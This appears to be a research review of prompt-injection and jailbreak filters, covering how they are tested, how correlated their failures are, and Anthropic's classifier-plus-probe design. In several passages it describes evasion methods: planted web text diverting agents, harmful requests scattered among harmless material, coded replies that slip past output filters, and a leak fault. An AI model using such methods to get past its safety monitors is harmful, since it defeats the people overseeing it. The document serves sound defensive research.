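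A trained filter can also read the instructions and the user's material as a single text. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to do this. With the threshold set to flag only 0.1% of harmless inputs, the filter detected 65% of prompt injections, compared with 9% for the first version of Prompt Guard. A version of PromptShield built from a much smaller model detected 31%. The filters differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much reading the instructions helped.

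Jacob and colleagues define messages sent directly to a chatbot, without an application's instructions, as free of prompt injection. They also exclude jailbreaks that don't subvert an application's instructions. Their results therefore help show whether a filter can detect attempts to divert an application from its task, but are little help in judging cases like the pharmacy visitor's, where the visitor doesn't try to divert anything.

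### Running under the instructions

There is less evidence on filters that take the primary model's instructions as their own. The closest is another experiment by Mu and colleagues, who gave each reply back to the model that had written it and asked for changes that would make it follow the instructions better. The results were mixed across their benchmarks. The researchers used versions of Llama 3 that they had fine-tuned, and these models edited replies instead of blocking prompts, so the results are only a rough guide to how such a filter would perform.

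Siska and Sankaran (2025), in *AttentionDefense*, gave a small model instructions and ignored the text it wrote, measuring instead its attention to each instruction token as it produced its first output token. Instructions of 20 tokens in a model with 32 attention heads give 20 × 32 = 640 numbers. A simple classifier then used these measurements to decide whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

With Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, the method had an F1 score of 0.86 on both known jailbreaks and new variants. The best version of GPT-4, prompted as an ordinary filter, scored 0.99 on known jailbreaks and 0.97 on new variants. Siska and Sankaran set the thresholds so that at least 99% of flags were correct. But the harmless test prompts were questions people had typed into a search engine, which don't look much like jailbreaks, so the thresholds might produce more false alarms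 on other prompts.

The instructions in this test were short safety rules written for the filter, such as a rule to ignore attempts to override instructions, not the primary model's instructions. An operator could use the primary model's instructions instead, but would have to regenerate the training data whenever those instructions changed. Long instructions may also be a problem, since the longest combination that Siska and Sankaran tried did worst.

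Phi-3.5-mini, a newer model with safety training, scored only 0.62. It refused or deflected 41% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 8% for Phi-2, yet its attention was less useful for detecting them. The secret-string method had a similar problem, since it missed attacks because the copy had resisted them. Attackers can also deliberately evade attention-based detection, as Jia and colleagues showed with Attention Tracker.

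### Checking the exchange against a goal

A filter that also receives the primary model's reply can check whether the model has already departed from its task. *AgentWatcher* (2026) instructs its monitor to treat a reply that does anything beyond the assigned task as a sign of an injected instruction. The monitor must also report an injected instruction when the reply is correct, so that it detects attacks even when the primary model resists them.

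AlignmentCheck, a prompted filter in Chennabasappa and colleagues' set of tools, compares the action an AI agent is about to take with the user's original request. It also receives a record of the agent's earlier steps. In one recorded run, an agent was shopping for Halloween costumes when planted text in a search result led it to list apartments instead. Six Llama models acting as the filter all flagged the change, although the smallest model's explanation criticised the costume search and did not mention the apartments.

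Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the checker on recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models. The table shows the results with Llama 4 Maverick as the checker.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Of the attacks that succeeded with no defence, AlignmentCheck missed 16% and Prompt Guard 2, which reads text without the user's goal, missed 43%. However, AlignmentCheck also blocked nearly a tenth of the tasks that the agents had completed. Both filters missed the same 10% of attacks, compared with the 7% expected if their failures had been independent. Their failures therefore overlap somewhat, even though the filters differ in size, training and the information they receive.

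The recorded runs used only one type of attack, and no attacker adapted to the checker. Smaller Llama models also stopped attacks when used as the checker, but two of them blocked so many legitimate actions that the agents became much less useful.

AlignmentCheck compares actions with the user's goal instead of the operator's instructions, which makes sense when the attacker is a third party who has planted text on a web page. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, so an action that carries out a harmful request matches the user's goal, and the comparison gives no reason to block it. To catch the airline passenger or the pharmacy visitor, AlignmentCheck would also need the operator's rules, and the pharmacy's rules would have to be accurate.

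Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that an attacker can write text that targets the checker as well as the agent. They therefore show the checker only the agent's reasoning and actions, not the web pages and other tool results the agent has read. Anthropic's filters worked better when they read the reply together with the prompt, but the added text can also contain an attack.

### The nearest comparison with and without context

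*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It tested Sheltron, a prompt injection detector, with and without the user's request, which is similar context to the operator's instructions but not the same. With the request, a random attack had a 0.91 chance of scoring higher than a random clean text, up from 0.86 without it. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of clean texts, Sheltron detected 9% of attacks with the request and 20% without it.

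Sheltron also raised more false alarms on clean results from the agents' tools, with the rate rising from 11% to 26% on AgentDojo and from 4% to 70% on another benchmark. Its documentation doesn't mention this use, so the detector may not have been trained for it. The result is a reason to avoid adding context to a filter that wasn't built to use it, but it is weak evidence about how filters designed to use context would perform.

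The same paper tested general models as judges and told them the user's request. With 1% of clean texts flagged, a Qwen model detected 57% and 54% of attacks on the two benchmarks, and a Llama model detected 55% and 78%. But the Qwen judge caught only 1% of the injections that were relevant to the user's task, while Sheltron caught 87%. We would expect this if knowing the task makes a related attack look legitimate.

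However, the judges also did badly on injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task, a variant of the airline case. Neither caught more than 20% of them, although a filter that has the user's request should easily detect such conflicts. This is probably because the judges were asked about actions and told not to flag ordinary requests between people. The researchers didn't vary the wording of these instructions, so they couldn't say how much it mattered. PromptSleuth checks directly whether the tasks are related and does much better on its own tests, which suggests that a filter's instructions matter as well as the text it sees.

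A proper test would run the same filter on the same prompts three times: with no instructions, with the primary model's real instructions, and with unrelated instructions of the same length. The unrelated instructions would separate the effect of the real instructions' content from the effect of a longer input. The prompts would have to include harmless requests outside the chatbot's job and requests that rely on false statements in its instructions, since most benchmarks contain few of the latter.

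## When the filter shares the primary model's training

A filter can be a separate model and still share much of the primary model's training. Shared training makes the two more likely to fail on the same prompts, but models with no known connection also make many of the same mistakes. A filter that shares the primary model's training can still be useful. Anthropic trains filters from its own Claude models, and these have stopped most of the jailbreaks that worked on Claude alone.

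### What two models can share

Two models share a base model if developers fine-tuned both from the same pretrained weights, even if the developers work for different companies. For example, NVIDIA made one of its safety filters from Meta's Llama 3.1, so an operator who puts that filter in front of a Llama 3.1 chatbot is using the same base model for both, even though they come from different suppliers.

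A filter and the model it guards may share a developer, as when a filter made from Claude Haiku guards Claude Sonnet. Their weights differ, but the developer may have trained both on the same text, with the same methods and the same idea of what counts as harmful.

Two models can also share fine-tuning data. If both learned what to refuse from the same examples, a kind of request missing from those examples may get past both. A filter that learned from another model's verdicts may pick up that model's mistakes.

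Finally, almost all large language models learn from similar public text. An operator can't avoid this overlap by changing suppliers.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment with small models, sharing a base model mattered much more than sharing pretraining data. Studies of commercial models usually can't separate these effects, because a company's models may share both.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between similar models

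A jailbreak found against one model transfers if it also works on another. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether similar models are more vulnerable to each other's jailbreaks. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They first measured how similarly two models represent ordinary prompts. For each of 10,000 harmless instructions, they recorded the model's internal state just before its reply, four fifths of the way through its layers. They then found the 100 other instructions with the closest states. The similarity of two models is

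|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

where G is the set of all links from an instruction to its neighbours in one model, and G′ is the same set for the other model. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Values above 0.5 were rare. Because the instructions were harmless, the measure doesn't depend on what the models refuse.

Angell and colleagues then gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts, which combined 33 known techniques with 313 harmful requests, and collected ten replies to each. Another language model scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful they were. A prompt's strength against a model is the average of its ten scores, and the prompt counts as a success if its highest score is at least 0.5.

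For each pair of models, they calculated the chance that a prompt that succeeded on one model was stronger against the other than a prompt that failed on the first. A result of 0.5 means strength against one model does not predict success on the other, and 1 means it predicts success perfectly. They did this in both directions, which gives 380 ordered pairs, and averaged the two results for each pair of models.

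Jailbreak strength always predicted transfer well between highly similar models. Between less similar models, it predicted transfer well for some pairs and poorly for others. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity therefore suggests that jailbreaks may transfer, but low similarity doesn't rule it out.

This measure shows whether jailbreak prompts rank in a similar order of effectiveness on two models, not how many prompts defeat both. The order could be the same even if many prompts worked on one model and very few on the other. Some techniques also work well on almost any model, which makes every pair look more alike. When Chang and colleagues subtracted that effect, much of the agreement between separately trained models disappeared.

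To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training a model from one family to imitate another family's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included some of the imitating model's own refusals in the training data to preserve its safety training. In the largest of three such experiments, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. The imitating model was never trained on the other's answers to harmful requests, so harmless training data can be enough to make two models share weaknesses.

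Jailbreaks found on a public base model can also carry over to models that companies have fine-tuned from it, as Tan, Wen and colleagues found in *One Leak Away* (2025).

Angell and colleagues tested only models that answer prompts, not filters. They recommend separate filters as a defence, partly because a filter doesn't have to be both helpful and harmless, and partly because developers can update it without changing the primary model. Their results are also a reason to pick a filter that represents prompts differently from the primary model, but the team didn't test whether this helps. Training a model to classify prompts may change its representations enough to make it fail differently from the primary model, even if both started from the same base model.

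### Models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) also studied shared mistakes on ordinary questions, where nobody is attacking the models, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a public Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's public HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

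| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 7 points | 2 points |
| Increase if both have the same architecture | 8 points | not measured |
| Increase if both are well above average in accuracy | 5 points | 14 points |

A statistical model estimated each increase with the other factors held constant. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the mean. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as having the same developer. Two strong models from different companies can therefore share more mistakes than two weaker ones from the same company.

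Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

They also studied how models mark other models' answers, which is closer to a filter's job. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was particularly strong for models from the judge's own company.

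The 60% figure can't serve as the failure correlation between a filter and a primary model, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A filter has only two verdicts, so any two filters that wrongly pass the same prompt have made the same mistake. The relevant rate for filters is how often both are wrong on the same prompt.

### Which differences help

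If company names are a poor guide, an operator needs another way to choose models that fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared two ways of measuring how differently models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. One measure compared the meanings of the answers. The other used file compression, which shortens a text by finding patterns in it. For two answers x and y, the compression distance is

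(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the length after compression and xy is the two answers joined together. If y repeats patterns from x, the joined text compresses to little more than the longer answer alone, and the distance is close to 0. Tieman and Markou also compared scrambled versions of the answers and subtracted the part of the distance that came only from which characters the models used.

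The researchers then tested whether compression distance or difference in meaning predicted shared failures on ten sets of questions with definite answers. Pairs of models with a larger compression distance shared fewer failures, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and difference in meaning. Shared failures, corrected for chance, fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the smallest compression distance to 0.086 among those with the largest. The relationship had the same direction in all ten sets but was distinguishable from chance in only four. Difference in meaning alone predicted almost nothing.

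A correlation of −0.216 is weak, so compression distance could help an operator draw up a shortlist but couldn't replace a test. Compression distance also requires long answers to compare, which a trained filter that returns only a score doesn't produce.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) examines a later stage of training, in which a model learns to give the kind of answer people prefer. The researchers ran simulated betting markets in which copies of a model bet on the right answer to questions with two possible answers. Errors by copies of one model correlated at 0.68 on average, and errors by models from different families at 0.40. Preference training raised the correlation between copies of one 8-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.80, and between copies of a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.47 to 0.75.

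This doesn't show that two different models with the same preference training will fail together, because preference training may just make one model answer more consistently from run to run, which would also raise the correlation between its copies. The correlation also rose when Begin and colleagues made sampling less random. Each trial used only 50 questions. In another test, they gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as low as the 0.40 they got by mixing two model families. So changing only the instructions can make copies of a model fail more independently, at least on these questions.

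### The choice of baseline

All these studies compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected from independent models, and the result depends heavily on how they calculate the expected overlap. A baseline that uses only each model's average accuracy ignores differences in question difficulty, so two models can seem to share a weakness just because some questions are hard for both, as in the earlier example with persuasion prompts.

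Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards, in slightly different versions, with a baseline that allows for difficulty. Nikhil Garg had also worked on the earlier study. In the new baseline, the chance that model j gets item i right is

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ reflects how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The extra agreement between models shrank greatly, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

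However, the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no extra agreement among them. The extra agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. The researchers also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement, so no single baseline is correct for every purpose.

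The right baseline for a filter depends on what the operator is deciding. An operator who wants to know how often one prompt defeats both models needs the actual joint failure rate, because a prompt that is hard for every model does as much damage as one that exploits shared training. An operator considering replacing the filter with one from another company needs to know how much of the overlap in failures would go away, since overlap caused by prompts that are hard for every model will mostly remain. Alotaibi and Ahmed made this distinction for jailbreaks by using an attack on the unprotected model as a control.

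Mistakes on exam questions are only indirect evidence about jailbreaks. They show that seemingly unrelated models can fail together, so operators should measure the overlap instead of guessing it from the supplier's name. But both models in these studies had the same job, whereas a filter and a primary model have different ones. Many of the errors in the studies also probably came from missing knowledge, while a jailbreak can work even when the primary model recognises the harm in a request. Finally, attackers look for prompts that both models get wrong, and exam questions aren't chosen that way.

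### Ten trained filters on the same prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public filters on 1,445 prompts, 935 harmful and 510 harmless. The filters were made from models by Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and Allen AI. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B did best overall, blocking 82% of the harmful prompts and allowing 91% of the harmless ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B allowed 97% of the harmless prompts but blocked only 22% of the harmful ones.

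Each of 291 harmful prompts got past at least seven of the ten filters. Most were role-play jailbreaks or requests presented as research. The published error rates imply that only about 140 prompts would have done this if the filters had failed independently. As with the exam questions, the filters may have failed together because they learned from similar examples or because some prompts are hard for any filter, and the test can't separate the two. The test also didn't include a primary model, so it doesn't show how many of the 291 prompts would have obtained a harmful answer.

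Young tested filters on prompts from public collections and on 145 prompts he had written for the study. The accuracy of one filter, Qwen3Guard, fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. He suggests that some filters had seen the public prompts in training, though he couldn't prove it. If so, a filter and a primary model trained on the same public jailbreaks could both do well on benchmarks but fail on new jailbreaks.

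Young also reports that accuracy fell for every filter, but this comparison is misleading for some of them. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that allows nearly everything gets many public prompts right and few new ones. Judging by the published totals for harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard still did much worse, blocking about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones. But Llama Guard 3 8B blocked about 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so it may not have got worse. He also wrote the new prompts using styles of attack he expected to work.

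The test confirmed that trained filters sometimes answer a prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron filter did this in 13.6% of its responses, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Some answers contained the harmful material the filters should have blocked. Young identified these responses automatically, by looking for long, conversational text, and checked only a sample by hand. He thinks the filters were falling back on their earlier training as general assistants.

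A shared base model could matter here, because a prompt that gets the primary model to play the helpful assistant might do the same to a filter with the same base. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss, since the filter itself produces harmful text. But users don't normally see what a filter writes, so the attack succeeds only if the operator's software lets the prompt through when it can't find a verdict in the filter's output. In that case, the attacker gets past the filter without making it call the prompt safe.

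### Anthropic's filters for its own models

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented filters that share a developer with the primary model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Like its 2026 successor, that version learned from examples generated from written rules. The researchers translated and reworded the examples and added known jailbreak techniques so the filters would learn to recognise the same content in many forms.

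In the main automated test in "Constitutional Classifiers", two filters made from Claude 3.5 Haiku guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model. One filter checked the prompt, and the other checked the reply as Sonnet generated it. The jailbreak attempts sought information about chemical weapons and used techniques absent from the filters' training examples. Attack success fell from 86% with no filters to under 5% with both. The filters raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

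At least 94% of the jailbreaks that worked without the filters therefore failed once the filters were in place, even though the filters and the primary model came from the same company. The failure correlation is unknown because the published figures don't include how often the filters passed attempts that Sonnet would have refused. Most of the attempts also came from a fixed collection, and no attacker revised them in response to the filters' verdicts.

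Sharma and colleagues also compared these filters with versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that were prompted to act as filters but had no extra training. The trained Haiku filters stopped more attacks, refused fewer ordinary prompts and cost less to run. So a smaller model from the primary model's family can, with the right training, be a better filter than a prompted model as large as the primary model. The researchers didn't test an equally well-trained filter from another company, so the comparison doesn't show whether sharing a developer did any harm.

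Size also helped when the training was the same. Sharma and colleagues trained filters from five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Young found the opposite in two families of public filters, but his comparison is harder to interpret. The small Llama Guard 3 blocked more harmful prompts than the large one, but it also blocked 36% of harmless prompts, while the large one blocked 3%.

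### People who tried to break the filters

An earlier prototype used filters that were more closely related to the primary model. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned them from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard that same model. They invited 405 people to attack the prototype, of whom about 183 actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none succeeded. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

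The researchers later took a random sample of the participants' prompts and removed the defences one at a time. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of cases with both filters and in 2% with the prompt filter alone. With no filters, Sonnet gave harmful answers to only about 14% of the prompts, and a version without safety training to about 16%. Sharma and colleagues think these last two rates were low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters. The filters may therefore have protected the model both by blocking prompts and by pushing attackers towards questions with less dangerous answers.

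One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault. The system kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the filter had flagged it. A fault like this can defeat a filter and a primary model together, however they were trained.

Cunningham and colleagues tested later versions, again with outside participants and rewards. They counted a serious vulnerability when a single attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

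| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% |
| Probe, then probe and filter together | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The separate filters had a weakness because each read only part of the exchange. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material, which the prompt filter missed, and have the model reply in coded language, which made little sense to a filter that read only the reply. A filter that reads the whole exchange can compare the prompt with the reply. In these tests, the developers used their existing prompt filter to read the whole exchange, with no special training. The Sheltron detector, by contrast, got worse in some respects when researchers gave it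 context.

Such attacks also made the primary model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two attacks of this general type. An attacker who has to get past both a filter and the primary model may therefore get a worse answer.

The fall from 13 vulnerabilities to 2 is weaker evidence than it looks. At the earlier rate, testers would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so finding two could easily be luck. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the filters mostly determine how robust the system is.

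The reported 1,736 hours of testing apply only to the final system, in the last row of the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. But experts outside the rewards programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the row above, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. A rewards programme can therefore miss attacks that a more determined group would find.

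### A probe that reads the primary model

The final system combines a filter made from Claude Haiku 4.5 with an activation probe on the primary model. Cunningham and colleagues chose this design after comparing three detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. The detectors were a probe that read every layer of the primary model, Claude Sonnet 4, and two external filters, one made from Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size.

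They ranked the exchanges by how suspicious each detector found them and measured how closely the rankings agreed. The probe's ranking agreed less with the Haiku filter's than the smaller external filter's did. Combining the probe with the Haiku filter also stopped more attacks than combining the two external filters. The combined score is

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are the two detectors' scores and α sets how much each counts. The researchers chose the best α for each pair on the same exchanges they used for the test, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new data. Giving the probe and the Haiku filter equal weight worked almost as well, however, and the final system gives the probe a weight of 0.55.

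This is surprising because the probe seems the least independent of the three. Everything it receives has passed through the model that the attacker is trying to mislead, while an external filter reads the text directly. One might expect a jailbreak that fools the primary model to fool the probe too, and two separate filters to make up for each other's mistakes.

Part of the explanation may be that both external filters were language models from one company, with the same kind of fine-tuning on the same kind of examples. The probe learned from similar examples, but it reads activations instead of text, so it may pick up different signs of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, which also helps explain how a probe could work on a model that has just been jailbroken.

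The comparison doesn't show that the probe fails independently of the primary model, because it covers only the detectors' rankings and not the primary model's decisions to answer or refuse. Agreement across a whole ranking can also differ from agreement about the few exchanges that get past both detectors. The exchanges came from a fixed collection, so the comparison doesn't test attackers who adapt to the probe. The middle-layer probe in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study failed completely against such attackers. The people who tested Anthropic's final system could adapt their prompts to it, but they couldn't see the activations that the probe reads.

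All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the primary models and the filters, wrote the forbidden questions and decided what counted as a serious vulnerability. Outsiders can't repeat the probe experiment without access to Claude's internals. The results describe Anthropic's practice only up to January 2026, when the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company may have changed the design for later models. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also used a two-stage design in 2025, but its first stage checked whether a conversation was about a dangerous subject, such as biology, instead of looking for jailbreaks. Such a first stage doesn't need to recognise a jailbreak technique, so it may still send a conversation that uses a new one to the second stage if the subject remains visible.
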